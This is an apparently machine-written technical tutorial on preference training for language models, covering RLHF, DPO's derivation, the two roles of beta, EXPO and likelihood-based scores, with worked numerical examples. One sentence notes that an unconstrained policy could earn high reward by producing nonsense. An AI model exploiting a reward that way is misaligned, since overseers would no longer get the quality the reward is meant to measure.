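# Training a language model and a reward together from chosen and rejected responses

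## Policies, rewards and preference pairs

Preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. It suits goals that are easier to recognise than to define, such as a polite tone or a useful summary. In the older method, developers first train a separate model on the labels to score answers, then train the language model to write answers that score well. Joint training develops the scoring and the writing together. In some versions, the language model's own probabilities serve as the score. In others, a second model scores the answers and continues to learn as the language model changes.

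Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats preference training as one part of "post-training", the stage after a model's initial training on web text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first and teaches the model to answer a question instead of continuing the text. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, is the newest part. According to Lambert, preference training mostly changes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in ability.

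### A language model as a policy

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ with $m$ tokens is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions, and a rule for choosing those actions is called a "policy". *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applies the term to language models, where the action is a response and the model chooses it by sampling.

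A product of several hundred numbers below one is too small to work with comfortably, so training uses its logarithm, the response log-likelihood, which is a sum over tokens:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Each term in this sum is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have lower log-likelihoods than short ones, regardless of quality. For example, ten tokens with probability 0.5 each give a log-likelihood of −6.9, and twenty such tokens give −13.9. Any method that uses log-likelihood as a score has to account for this effect of length.

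Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, each a single token. The reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their log-likelihoods are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. The probabilities must add up to one, so when one response gains probability, the others together lose the same amount. The same constraint applies to real policies, but there the probability can also move to or from an enormous number of responses that nobody has looked at.

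SFT trains the policy on example responses by minimising the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. If the example is A, the loss starts at 0.69, and training pushes A's probability towards one and lowers the probabilities of B and C. The loss does not mark B as worse than C, or as bad at all. SFT also needs somebody to write a good answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

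### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "wins" and "loses"). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests apologizing and proposing a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. In the small case above, the only label will be "A preferred to B", so C appears in no pair.

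Comparisons are popular partly because absolute scores work badly. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores, while tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores. Comparisons are still noisy. The people who labelled training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

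Many pairs now involve no human judge. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert describes datasets in which a strong model picks the better response. He also describes the data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025. Their developers took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. "Preferred" here means little more than "written by the bigger model", so a method trained on such pairs does not necessarily learn human preferences.

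To turn labels into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the difference between two rewards fixes how often one response beats the other:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between zero and one. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of one gives 0.73 and a difference of two gives 0.88. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by modelling a judge who perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula is exact.

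Fitting a reward then means choosing the parameters $\phi$ of a scoring model $r_\phi$ that make the observed labels most probable, or equivalently minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the pairs in the dataset. The quantity inside the sigmoid is the margin, the chosen score minus the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, identifies the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. For the label "A preferred to B", a scoring model that rates the two equally has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693. A margin of one brings the loss down to 0.31, and a margin of three to 0.05.

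The loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards, so adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. A reward of four therefore has no meaning by itself, and pairs drawn within prompts give no basis for comparing rewards across prompts. InstructGPT's developers had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the rewards to make the human-written demonstrations average zero.

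In the small case, one label also leaves the rewards largely undetermined. With a single undisputed verdict for A, no finite margin is best, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. When judges disagree, the best margin is finite. For example, it is about one if 73 of 100 judges prefer A. The loss does not involve C's reward at all. A neural network will still output a reward for C, but it will depend on what C has in common with other text in the training data.

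Preferences can also form a cycle, which no reward can reproduce. Zeng and colleagues construct an example with three people, each of whom ranks three answers consistently. When their votes are pooled, two thirds prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. A reward that matched these votes would have to score the first answer higher than itself. Lambert calls Bradley-Terry "not a law of nature, but a useful approximation", which seems fair, and nearly every method discussed below relies on that approximation.

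### The two-stage method

The two-stage method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins by fitting an explicit reward model. Developers usually take the SFT model and replace its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with a linear head that outputs one number for the whole response. They train this network on the preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. InstructGPT's reward models had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because the smaller size saved computation and training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable. In cross-validation, such models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences from labellers whose data they were trained on and 69.6% from other labellers. The labellers agreed with one another about 72% of the time, so a much higher score was unlikely.

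Next the developers freeze the reward model and train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and it uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

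$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy now writes, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because the average is over the policy's own responses, the penalty is heavy when the policy favours responses the reference model hardly ever produced, and fairly light when the policy only stops producing some of the reference model's responses.

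The coefficient beta ($\beta$) converts that movement into a penalty in units of reward. Suppose a fitted reward model gives A a reward of one, and B and C a reward of zero. The table compares three policies.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | KL | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
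| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The policy that always answers A does worse than no training when beta is 1, but it is the best of the three when beta is 0.1.

The policy is penalised for moving away from an older model mainly because the reward model is trustworthy only near the responses it was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues, who sampled their first pairs from the original language model, used the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward was valid. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent, since their labellers judged only style and an unconstrained policy could have earned a high reward with nonsense. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, whereas maximising the reward alone would favour a single top-scoring answer.

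Maximising the objective takes reinforcement learning because the reward is computed only after the policy has sampled a sequence of discrete tokens, and ordinary gradients do not pass through that sampling. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. PPO also needs a critic, a network that estimates the remaining reward at each token. A standard run therefore involves a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a critic, and has to generate new text throughout training. The results justified this complexity, as labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

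### Three meanings of joint training

The two-stage method trains the reward model and the language model separately, and information flows only from the reward model to the language model. Researchers have used "joint", or similar words, for three quite different ways of ending this separation.

One way to train a language model and a reward together is to compute the reward from the policy's own likelihoods. Rafailov and colleagues did this in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which relies on the KL-penalised objective having a known best policy for any given reward. They write that "the policy network represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward". Training uses the preference pairs and a supervised loss, without a separate reward model or sampling.

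Alternatively, the reward model can keep its own weights, with training alternating between it and the policy. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) treats fitting the reward and policy as one problem over demonstrations and preference pairs. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the concern that a frozen reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses drift away from the reward model's training data, and updates the reward model with the policy's newer responses. *Cooper* (2025) updates both models within each training iteration.

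A single network can also generate answers and grade them in writing. In *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model generates several answers to a question, then receives them back in a new prompt and writes a score for each. These scores serve as the rewards for the answers. To keep the grading accurate, the same training run includes responses already ranked by humans or an AI, and the model receives more reward the more closely its scores match that ranking.

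These arrangements couple the reward and the policy to different degrees. The two are fully coupled when the reward is computed from the policy's likelihoods, because with the reference model fixed, any change in the reward for response A relative to response B also changes how often the policy writes A relative to B. The coupling is looser in a network that grades in text, since its grade for an answer and its probability of producing that answer are separate outputs, though changes to the shared weights may affect both. Two separate networks affect each other only through data, as the policy's responses are used to train the reward model and the reward model's scores are used to train the policy.

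DPO is thus a joint method in the likelihood sense, and it is now also a common baseline for newer joint methods. "Standard preference optimisation" here covers both DPO and the two-stage method.

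## How a model's likelihoods define a reward

In the two-stage method, reinforcement learning searches for the policy that does best under a fixed reward and a KL penalty. In principle the search is unnecessary, because a short calculation gives the exact best policy for any reward. DPO uses this calculation in reverse to find the reward for which a given policy would be best. The preference labels can therefore train a reward by changing the policy's own probabilities.

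### From a reward to its best policy, and back

The derivation, which Rafailov and colleagues give in full, treats one prompt at a time. The expected reward and the KL divergence are both averages over the policy's own responses, so the objective is a single average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

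$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability in the denominator. The product $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ is not yet a probability distribution, because its sum over all responses is generally not one. That sum is the normalising constant:

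$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

Dividing the product by $Z(x)$, and subtracting $\log Z(x)$ to compensate, gives

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\frac{1}{Z(x)}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\big)}\Big)-\log Z(x)$$

The average is now a KL divergence between the policy and the distribution in the denominator. It is smallest when the two are identical, and $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. The best policy is therefore the denominator itself:

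$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

In the small case, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards are one for A and zero for B and C. With beta at 1, multiplying A's probability by $e$ gives weights of 1.36, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing these by their sum, 1.86, gives the best policy, which is about (0.73, 0.16, 0.11). Its objective is 0.62, better than any of the three policies in the earlier table. B and C keep their ratio of three to two because they have the same reward.

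Real language models have far too many possible responses for anyone to compute $Z(x)$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ responses of ten tokens alone. But the formula can also be solved for the reward, by taking logarithms and rearranging:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

For A, the two terms are 0.38 and 0.62, which add up to the reward of one. For B, they are −0.62 and 0.62, which add up to zero.

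The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. When the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's goes into the sigmoid, the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel. Replacing the unknown best policy with the policy in training then gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

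This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ as the score:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and training on the label "A preferred to B" has moved the policy's probabilities from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The log-ratio is $\log(0.6/0.5)=+0.182$ for A and $\log(0.2/0.3)=-0.405$ for B. Their difference is 0.588, so the margin is 0.059 and the loss is 0.664. Before training, every log-ratio was zero and the loss was 0.693, even though A was already more likely than B. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that without dividing by the reference probabilities, the loss could give credit for responses the base model already favoured.

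Each pair requires four log-likelihoods, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its two log-likelihoods before training starts. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use. Rafailov and colleagues set beta to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation. Where they had no SFT model to use as the reference, they made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

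### Rewards that differ only by prompt

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends on the prompt alone, so that $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$ for some function $f$. Equivalent rewards have the same margins, so they predict the same preferences. They also have the same best policy, because adding $f(x)$ multiplies both $Z(x)$ and every term $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, which cancels. In the small case, rewards of (11, 10, 10) lead to the same policy as (1, 0, 0).

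Equivalent rewards therefore can't be told apart from the labels or the final policy, so a method loses nothing by learning only one reward from each class. DPO learns the one for which $Z(x)$ equals one. For (1, 0, 0) with beta at 1, this means subtracting 0.62 from each reward, which gives (0.38, −0.62, −0.62). Every class contains exactly one such reward. If there were two, their policies would differ by a factor that depends only on the prompt. Each policy's probabilities add up to one, so that factor would have to be one and the two rewards would be the same.

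Every reward thus has an equivalent that some policy can express as a log-ratio, provided that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. This is the basis for the claim that a language model can double as a reward model without loss of generality. The result does not show whether training on a limited set of pairs will find a good reward.

The restriction also fixes the reward's zero point, which InstructGPT's developers had to choose by hand. A response has an implicit reward of zero when the trained model and the reference model give it the same probability. PPO uses a learned critic or an average human score as a similar baseline, and Rafailov and colleagues warn that updates can be very noisy without one. Rewards are still not comparable across prompts, because an implicit reward measures only how far a response's probability has moved from its value under the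 reference model.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which training changes the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the last bracket raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. It constrains only the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and that difference can grow while both fall. The sigmoid in front is the weight on each pair. This weight is 0.95 when the implicit reward puts the rejected response three points ahead, 0.5 when the two are level, and 0.05 when the chosen response is three points ahead.

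Training an explicit reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss weights each pair's gradient in the same way, but a misranked pair changes only the reward model. DPO is the simplest form of joint training because the same parameters produce both the implicit reward and the text. An update on a misranked pair therefore changes both, and the pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its ranking improves.

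In the small case, the move to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) lowers the weight only from 0.5 to 0.485. With beta at 0.1, a margin of one requires a difference of ten between the log-ratios, which means multiplying the odds of A over B by about 22,000. Long responses easily reach a difference that would be extreme for a single token. For example, making each of 200 tokens 5% more likely raises a response's log-likelihood by nearly ten.

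Rafailov and colleagues consider the weight essential. As evidence, they cite an older baseline, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-likelihood of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On summarisation, their sample outputs from this baseline degenerated into repetitions of the word "when". A log-likelihood has no lower limit, so an unweighted loss can keep falling indefinitely as rejected responses become less likely. This explanation is plausible, but the baseline also lacked a reference model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight.

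A ranking is "wrong" here if it contradicts the label, and the ranking is measured relative to the reference model. If an annotator mislabeled a pair, a policy that has learned the better answer will rank the pair against its label, and the pair will get a large weight. Conversely, a pair can be ranked correctly and get a small weight while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. Suppose the reference model gave the rejected response twenty times the probability of the chosen one, and training has cut that ratio to two. With beta at 1, the margin is 2.3 and the weight is only 0.09.

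### What the derivation assumes

DPO has the same solution as the two-stage method only under certain conditions. The Bradley-Terry model must describe the preferences. Training must reach the minimum of the loss, because the formula for the reward holds for a policy that is exactly optimal. The policy class must also contain the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derive that optimum for a policy that can assign any probabilities, but in a neural network, changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. Finally, the pairs must cover the responses that matter, and those in the small case leave out C. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two methods as only conditionally equal. The comparison with reinforcement learning below covers how far these conditions hold in practice.

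### The two jobs of beta

Beta enters DPO as the coefficient on the KL penalty, and most descriptions keep that meaning. Lambert writes that it explicitly sets the KL distance, and in *SP^2DPO* (2026) it controls how strongly the reference model anchors the policy. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) instead treats a larger beta as stronger pressure from the preferences. Both readings are partly right because beta has two roles, which Kruzhilov (2026) separates in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*.

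Beta's first role is to convert changes in probability into predicted preferences. If 73 of 100 judges prefer A to B, the reward margin that minimizes the loss is about one. Suppose the reference model's odds of A over B are 5:3. To reach that margin, the policy must raise the odds to about 4.5:1 when beta is 1, and to roughly 37,000:1 when beta is 0.1. At the minimum of the loss, then, a smaller beta means a policy further from the reference model, which is how beta is usually interpreted.

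Kruzhilov adds that the beta in DPO's loss is $\lambda/s$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty and $s$ is the scale of the judges' random error. The pairs determine only this ratio, so a beta of 0.1 could come from $\lambda = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, or from $\lambda = 1$ and $s = 10$. On this view, it makes sense to give each pair its own beta based on how reliable its label is, as *SP^2DPO* proposes.

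Beta also multiplies the gradient. Before training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the log-ratio difference is exactly $-\beta/2$. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so halving beta halves the first step. Too small a beta can therefore leave the policy close to the reference model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if beta only set the strength of the penalty for moving away from it.

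Kruzhilov observed this when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with SGD on HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences. At a fixed learning rate, the final KL divergence was 0.83 per token with beta at 0.002 and 0.54 with beta at 0.01. The policy barely moved at the smallest beta values. The initial gradients were proportional to beta to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of beta.

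He explains the pattern by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops once its gradient falls below some tolerance $\tau$. The log-ratio difference at that point is

$$\Delta^{*}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big)$$

If beta is below $2\tau$, the gradient starts out under the tolerance and training never starts. The margin is largest when beta is about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks above that. Kruzhilov's runs suggest a tolerance of about 0.0006, for which the formula gives a margin of 270 at a beta of 0.0015, 464 at the peak near 0.0028, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. These are idealised upper limits for a single pair. Real margins stay below them, but the measured curve rises and falls in the same way.

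Losses are also hard to compare between runs with different betas, because the loss depends only on the product of beta and the log-ratio difference. In the small case, a difference of 0.588 with a beta of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.664, and so does a difference of 0.294 with a beta of 0.2. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels, one with twice the beta and half the learning rate of the other. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three. Their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges answers to 805 instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points.

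His remedy is to subtract $\log 2$ from the loss and divide by beta:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the log-ratio difference. The minimum is unchanged, but the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ now starts at $-1/2$ for every beta. As beta approaches zero, the loss becomes $-\Delta/2$, which weights every pair equally, however well the model already ranks it. Kruzhilov found this limiting case less stable than any positive beta, which is consistent with the explanation of why DPO needs its per-pair weight.

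The gradient problem is mild for most users because they train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so a constant factor like beta largely cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that beta cancels almost completely in its usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. Under AdamW, he saw the slowdown only when beta was about 0.00001 or lower. His new loss did not produce better models than DPO with a suitably adjusted learning rate, and he does not claim that it should. All the experiments used models of up to about 4 billion parameters and trained only small added sets of weights. The warning about comparing losses is more widely useful, because it follows from the formula and applies with any optimiser.

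### Can DPO leave a good policy alone?

Suppose the reference model already answers some prompts ideally and others badly. Training should preserve the ideal answers and improve the bad ones. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that DPO cannot do both. Their proof also covers a broad family of losses that depend on the policy only through how it changes the relative probabilities of two responses from those of the reference model.

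The proof is easiest to follow with two prompts, each with two possible responses. On both prompts, two thirds of judges prefer the first response. Hu and colleagues count a policy as ideal when its odds match the judges' odds, here 2:1. The reference model is ideal on the "good" prompt, but its odds on the "bad" prompt are 1:2. DPO's loss depends on the judges' votes and on the change from the reference model. Because the votes are the same for both prompts, the change that minimizes the loss is also the same. With beta at 1, this change doubles the odds, so they improve to 1:1 on the bad prompt but overshoot to 4:1 on the good one.

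Their alternative, EXPO, compares the policy's probabilities with the judges' votes directly. One version adds two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\log\Big(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The first term is smallest when the policy's odds match the judges'. The second amounts to SFT on the reference model's own outputs, which holds the policy near the reference model and needs no labels. On the good prompt both terms favour 2:1, so nothing moves. On the bad prompt the result is a compromise:

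| Method | Good prompt | Bad prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2:1 | 1:2 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 4:1 | 1:1 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8:1 | 2:1 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 2,048:1 | 512:1 |
| EXPO, λ = 1 | 2:1 | 1:1 |
| EXPO, λ = 0.05 | 2:1 | 1.9:1 |

A second version of EXPO uses a squared error. It moves the policy's probability of writing the chosen response rather than the rejected one towards a weighted average of the same probability under the reference model and the share of judges who voted for the chosen response.

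The table also illustrates a related criticism that *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) made earlier. As beta falls, DPO's solution moves from the reference model towards a policy that always gives the most preferred response. It never settles on the judges' own proportions, whereas EXPO's solution does when $\lambda$ is small.

The theorem is sound, but how much it matters depends on what counts as ideal. The KL-penalised objective rewards a policy for writing the preferred response more often, so moving from 2:1 to 4:1 is the intended result. This can be harmful when two answers are about equally popular, as with jokes or opening lines, because a model that always gives the slight favourite loses variety for little gain. But if a third of the judges picked a wrong answer by mistake, there is no reason for the model to write it a third of the time.

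Matching the judges' odds is also a strange target for long text. The target policy is the best policy from the derivation above when beta is 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability. Two answers that judges like equally would have to be equally likely, even if one has ten tokens and the other 200. No ordinary language model comes close to this, because each extra token lowers a response's probability. EXPO also still uses an implicit reward, despite its subtitle, "No Need for an Implicit Reward Model". Its first term equals $-\log\sigma(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with the log-likelihood as the reward.

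The guarantee for good prompts also requires the proportion of judges who prefer each response, but many datasets have only one label per pair. Hu and colleagues point out that with such data DPO's minimum no longer depends on the reference model, since the loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. EXPO's squared-error version still has a finite target, but it isn't the ideal policy. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, as in some of their experiments, and one label for the first response on the good prompt, the target probability for that response is 93%, not the two thirds that the reference model already had right. Any preservation of the reference model's behavior on good prompts would have to come from similar prompts with opposing labels.

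Both versions of EXPO behaved as predicted on small artificial problems with known preferences. Hu and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and had GPT-4 compare each method's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. Both versions of EXPO won more of these comparisons than DPO did, and their outputs were somewhat more varied, with 33–35% distinct word pairs against DPO's 29%, which is the kind of benefit the theory predicts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval 2, the squared-error version and DPO had practically the same raw win rate (14.64% and 14.62%), but the squared-error version led by 20.3% to 16.7% after adjustment for length. These results make EXPO a reasonable alternative to DPO, particularly where variety matters, but they don't show that DPO makes already good answers worse. Testing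 that would require measuring how each method changed the answers to prompts on which the reference model did well, which Hu and colleagues did only in the artificial problems.

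## Likelihood-based scores and the losses built on them

DPO scores each response by the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model, then applies $-\log\sigma$ to the margin between two scores to get the loss. Other direct methods change the score, the function applied to the margin, or both. Several drop the reference model and compute the score from the policy's log-likelihood alone. Such a score always ranks responses, but it isn't always a reward in the sense of the previous section, where the trained policy is the best policy for that reward under some penalty.

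### Unlikelihood training

The idea of lowering the probability of bad text is older than preference training. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced a loss that discourages language models from repeating themselves. As *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes it, the loss adds a penalty at each position for every unwanted token $c$:

$$-\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(c\mid x,\,y_{<t})\big)$$

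The unwanted tokens are those that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next token. The penalty for an unwanted token $c$ is near zero when $c$ is unlikely, and it grows without limit as the probability of $c$ approaches one.

Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, write the same loss for preference pairs, with SFT on the chosen response and the penalty on each token of the rejected one. The loss has no margin, and the penalty fades once the rejected response is unlikely, whether or not the chosen response has become more likely. The baseline that Rafailov and colleagues called unlikelihood training was harsher because its penalty on the rejected response never faded.

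Like unlikelihood training, preference methods use negative examples, but they also compare each one with a better response. RRHF appeared in April 2023, and SLiC-HF and DPO followed in May. Lambert counts SLiC-HF as the first modern direct method. RRHF came earlier, but its main experiments used a separate reward model to rank the responses. Unlikelihood training also inspired ORPO in 2024, after SFT on chosen responses was found to make rejected ones more likely too.

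### Four scores and one pair

The simplest score is the raw log-likelihood, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is high when the policy is likely to write exactly the response $y$. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) and *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO; Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) both use it.

*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) and *SimPO* (2024) divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens $m$, which is called length normalisation. The result, $\frac{1}{m}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, is high when the tokens are predictable on average.

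Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, turn this average into log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad p=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{m}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the response. DPO and its variant IPO, which has a different loss, use the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is high when training has made the response more likely.

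Suppose the chosen response has 20 tokens, with a log-likelihood of −24 under the policy and −25 under the reference model. The rejected response has 10 tokens, with log-likelihoods of −14 and −13.

| Score | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-likelihood | −24 | −14 | −10 |
| Log-likelihood per token | −1.2 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| Log-odds | −0.84 | −1.12 | +0.28 |
| Log-ratio, before beta | +1 | −1 | +2 |

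Only the raw score ranks the rejected response higher, because the chosen response is longer. The chosen response's tokens are more predictable on average, so ten of them contribute −12, which is higher than the rejected response's −14, but the other ten add another −12. Dividing by length removes this penalty. The log-ratio removes it by subtracting the reference model's score, which the extra length also lowers. The reference model's raw margin is −12, so the policy's margin of −10 is an improvement of two.

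Length still affects the score under either correction. Adding ten easily predicted tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.2, to the rejected response would lower its raw score to −16 but raise its average to −0.8, well above the chosen response's. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the same small change in every token's probability shifts it twice as much for a response twice as long.

The log-odds always rank two responses in the same order as the per-token score, because they rise whenever $p$ rises. However, a small change in $\log p$ changes the log-odds by $1/(1-p)$ times as much, which is 1.4 times at a $p$ of 0.3 and ten times at 0.9. Hong and colleagues describe this factor as strengthening the gradient when the likelihood is low, but the factor increases with the likelihood.

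The ORPO paper also interprets odds of $k$ as meaning that the policy is $k$ times as likely to write the response as not to write it. That would be true if $p$ were the full probability of the response, but ORPO's $p$ is length-normalised, as *RainbowPO* (2024) points out. The chosen response above has odds of 0.43, while the policy's probability of writing it is about $4\times10^{-11}$. Without the normalisation, $1-p$ would be very close to one, so the log-odds would nearly equal the raw log-likelihood.

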